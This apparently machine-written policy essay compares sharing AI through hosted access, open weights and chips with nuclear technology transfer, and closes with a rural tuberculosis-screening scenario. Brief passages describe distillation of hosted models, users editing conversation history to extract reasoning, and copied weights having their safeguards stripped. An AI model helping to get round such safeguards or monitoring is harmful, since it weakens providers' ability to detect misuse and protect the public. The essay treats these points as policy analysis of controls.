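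*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, explains that distillation transfers selected skills to smaller systems but can't fully reproduce a leading model or remove the need for advanced chips. Researchers in Shanghai, for example, chose about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them, and built 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the Chinese had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. Each side has reasons to make its claim, and the documents do not settle the question.

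Sharing AI's benefits through hosted access gives away a little of what open weights would, because users can train their own model on the hosted model's outputs, a process called distillation. Anthropic says the copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Nuclear power has no equivalent, since a country that imports its neighbour's electricity learns nothing about enrichment from it.

Better defences seem to slow the copying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced in October, including one that stops users from editing a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning. In November, The Business Times reported that Z.AI, a Chinese developer, had missed the planned release of its next flagship model, partly because such safeguards had become more effective.

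### Why control may be easier than with reactors

An AI provider can cut off access to a hosted model in seconds, but a country that supplies a reactor has no such control over it. After Canada ended its cooperation with India, the CIRUS reactor kept running until 2010. A provider can also block questions about pathogens while still answering questions about crops, whereas a reactor cannot produce electricity without also producing plutonium. And the provider can record every request, which gives it far more information than the IAEA gets from seals, cameras and occasional visits.

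These are large advantages, but they depend on the provider noticing misuse in time. Brundage compares the speed of misuse with nuclear "breakout", the time a state needs to make a weapon once it has decided to. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed for a breakout time of about a year. He thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take hours, minutes or seconds, though others could take months. Closing an account does not recover answers the user has already saved.

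The provider of a hosted model can cut off access, which reassures the provider but also worries honest recipients. Dennis and her co-authors warn that a powerful government could use shared AI to press poorer countries into policies against their interests. The IAEA kept supplier vetoes out of its fuel bank to avoid a similar worry.

Advanced chips offer another means of control because, unlike weights, they are physical objects that inspectors can count. Several proposals in Hatz's review treat them like fissile material. Brundage, like Belfield, stresses how few companies can make them, and expects them to be easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. Recent events partly support him. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences aimed at Chinese companies' use of large amounts of computing power in data centres abroad. According to The Business Times' sources, the Chinese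 developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely.

Chips are more like centrifuges than uranium, however, because training a model does not use them up. The same chips can train a crop-advice model one month and a cyber weapon the next, so a government that gives them away has to trust every later user. Renting out computing power avoids that problem, because the provider can see roughly what users are doing and stop them.

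The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps falling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that China's DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10^24 for the May 2025 version of its R1 model:

2.1 × 10^25 ÷ 4.0 × 10^24 ≈ 5

DeepSeek's model used about a fifth as much computing as GPT-4 but scored 142 on Epoch AI's index, compared with GPT-4's 126. That 16-point difference is twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. Better bomb designs may also need less uranium, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody has found a similar minimum for the computing that AI needs. A limit on chips that holds back dangerous models today would have to tighten every year to have the same effect.

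Chip controls also do little to stop criminals from using models that people have already downloaded, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. The controls can still delay the next generation of dangerous models.

### One health service, three forms of access

Suppose a health ministry wants a service to screen for tuberculosis in 500 rural clinics. It should examine a chest X-ray, mark anything suspicious and advise the nurse on what to do next. A foreign company offers the service in three forms.

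The company could supply a narrow model that runs on a laptop in each clinic. It would work offline, which matters because only 12% of rural residents in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, against 47% in the cities, according to a study that Dennis and her co-authors cite. The company could not recall the model but would have little reason to, since a thief would get only an X-ray reader. But the nurse could not ask it about a patient who also has HIV and is already taking several drugs.

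With hosted access to a general model, she could. Cost would not be the main obstacle. In early 2025 a leading model cost about $18 for a million tokens (fragments of words) in each direction. If the clinics sent 5,000 X-rays a day and each used a thousand tokens each way, the bill would be:

5,000 × 1,000 = 5 million tokens each way a day

5 × $18 = $90 a day, or about $33,000 a year

The company could also protect the service from abuse. If someone stole a clinic's password and asked for help breaking into a computer network, the request would stand out among the X-rays, and the company could close that account without affecting the other 499 clinics. But patients' records would go abroad, and an order from the company's government could cut off the service to all 500 clinics at once. The American embargo on Anthropic's latest models in 2026 gives the ministry good reason to plan for a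 cutoff.

The ministry could instead run a general model's weights on its own servers. The records would stay in the country, and nobody abroad could switch the service off. The ministry would have to buy chips and hire people to maintain them, and the clinics would still need a connection to the capital. The company could not stop a technician from copying the model and removing its safeguards.

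That matters little if the weights are already public, because the technician could have downloaded them at home and refusing the ministry would protect nobody. But if the company lends the ministry a private copy of its best unpublished model, the model's security depends on the ministry's servers. An AI agency would have good reason to demand inspections for a private copy, but not for a public one.

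The ministry would probably do best with narrow models in the clinics and a public general model in the capital. Tuberculosis looks the same as it did four months ago, so patients lose little if a clinic uses an older model. An attacker with an older model loses more, because defenders with newer models may find and repair software flaws first. Older models are therefore safer to share than new ones, but only where people install the repairs. The attacks on Firefox worked because users did not yet have the fix, and a health ministry with old computers and few technicians is likely to be among the last to install one.
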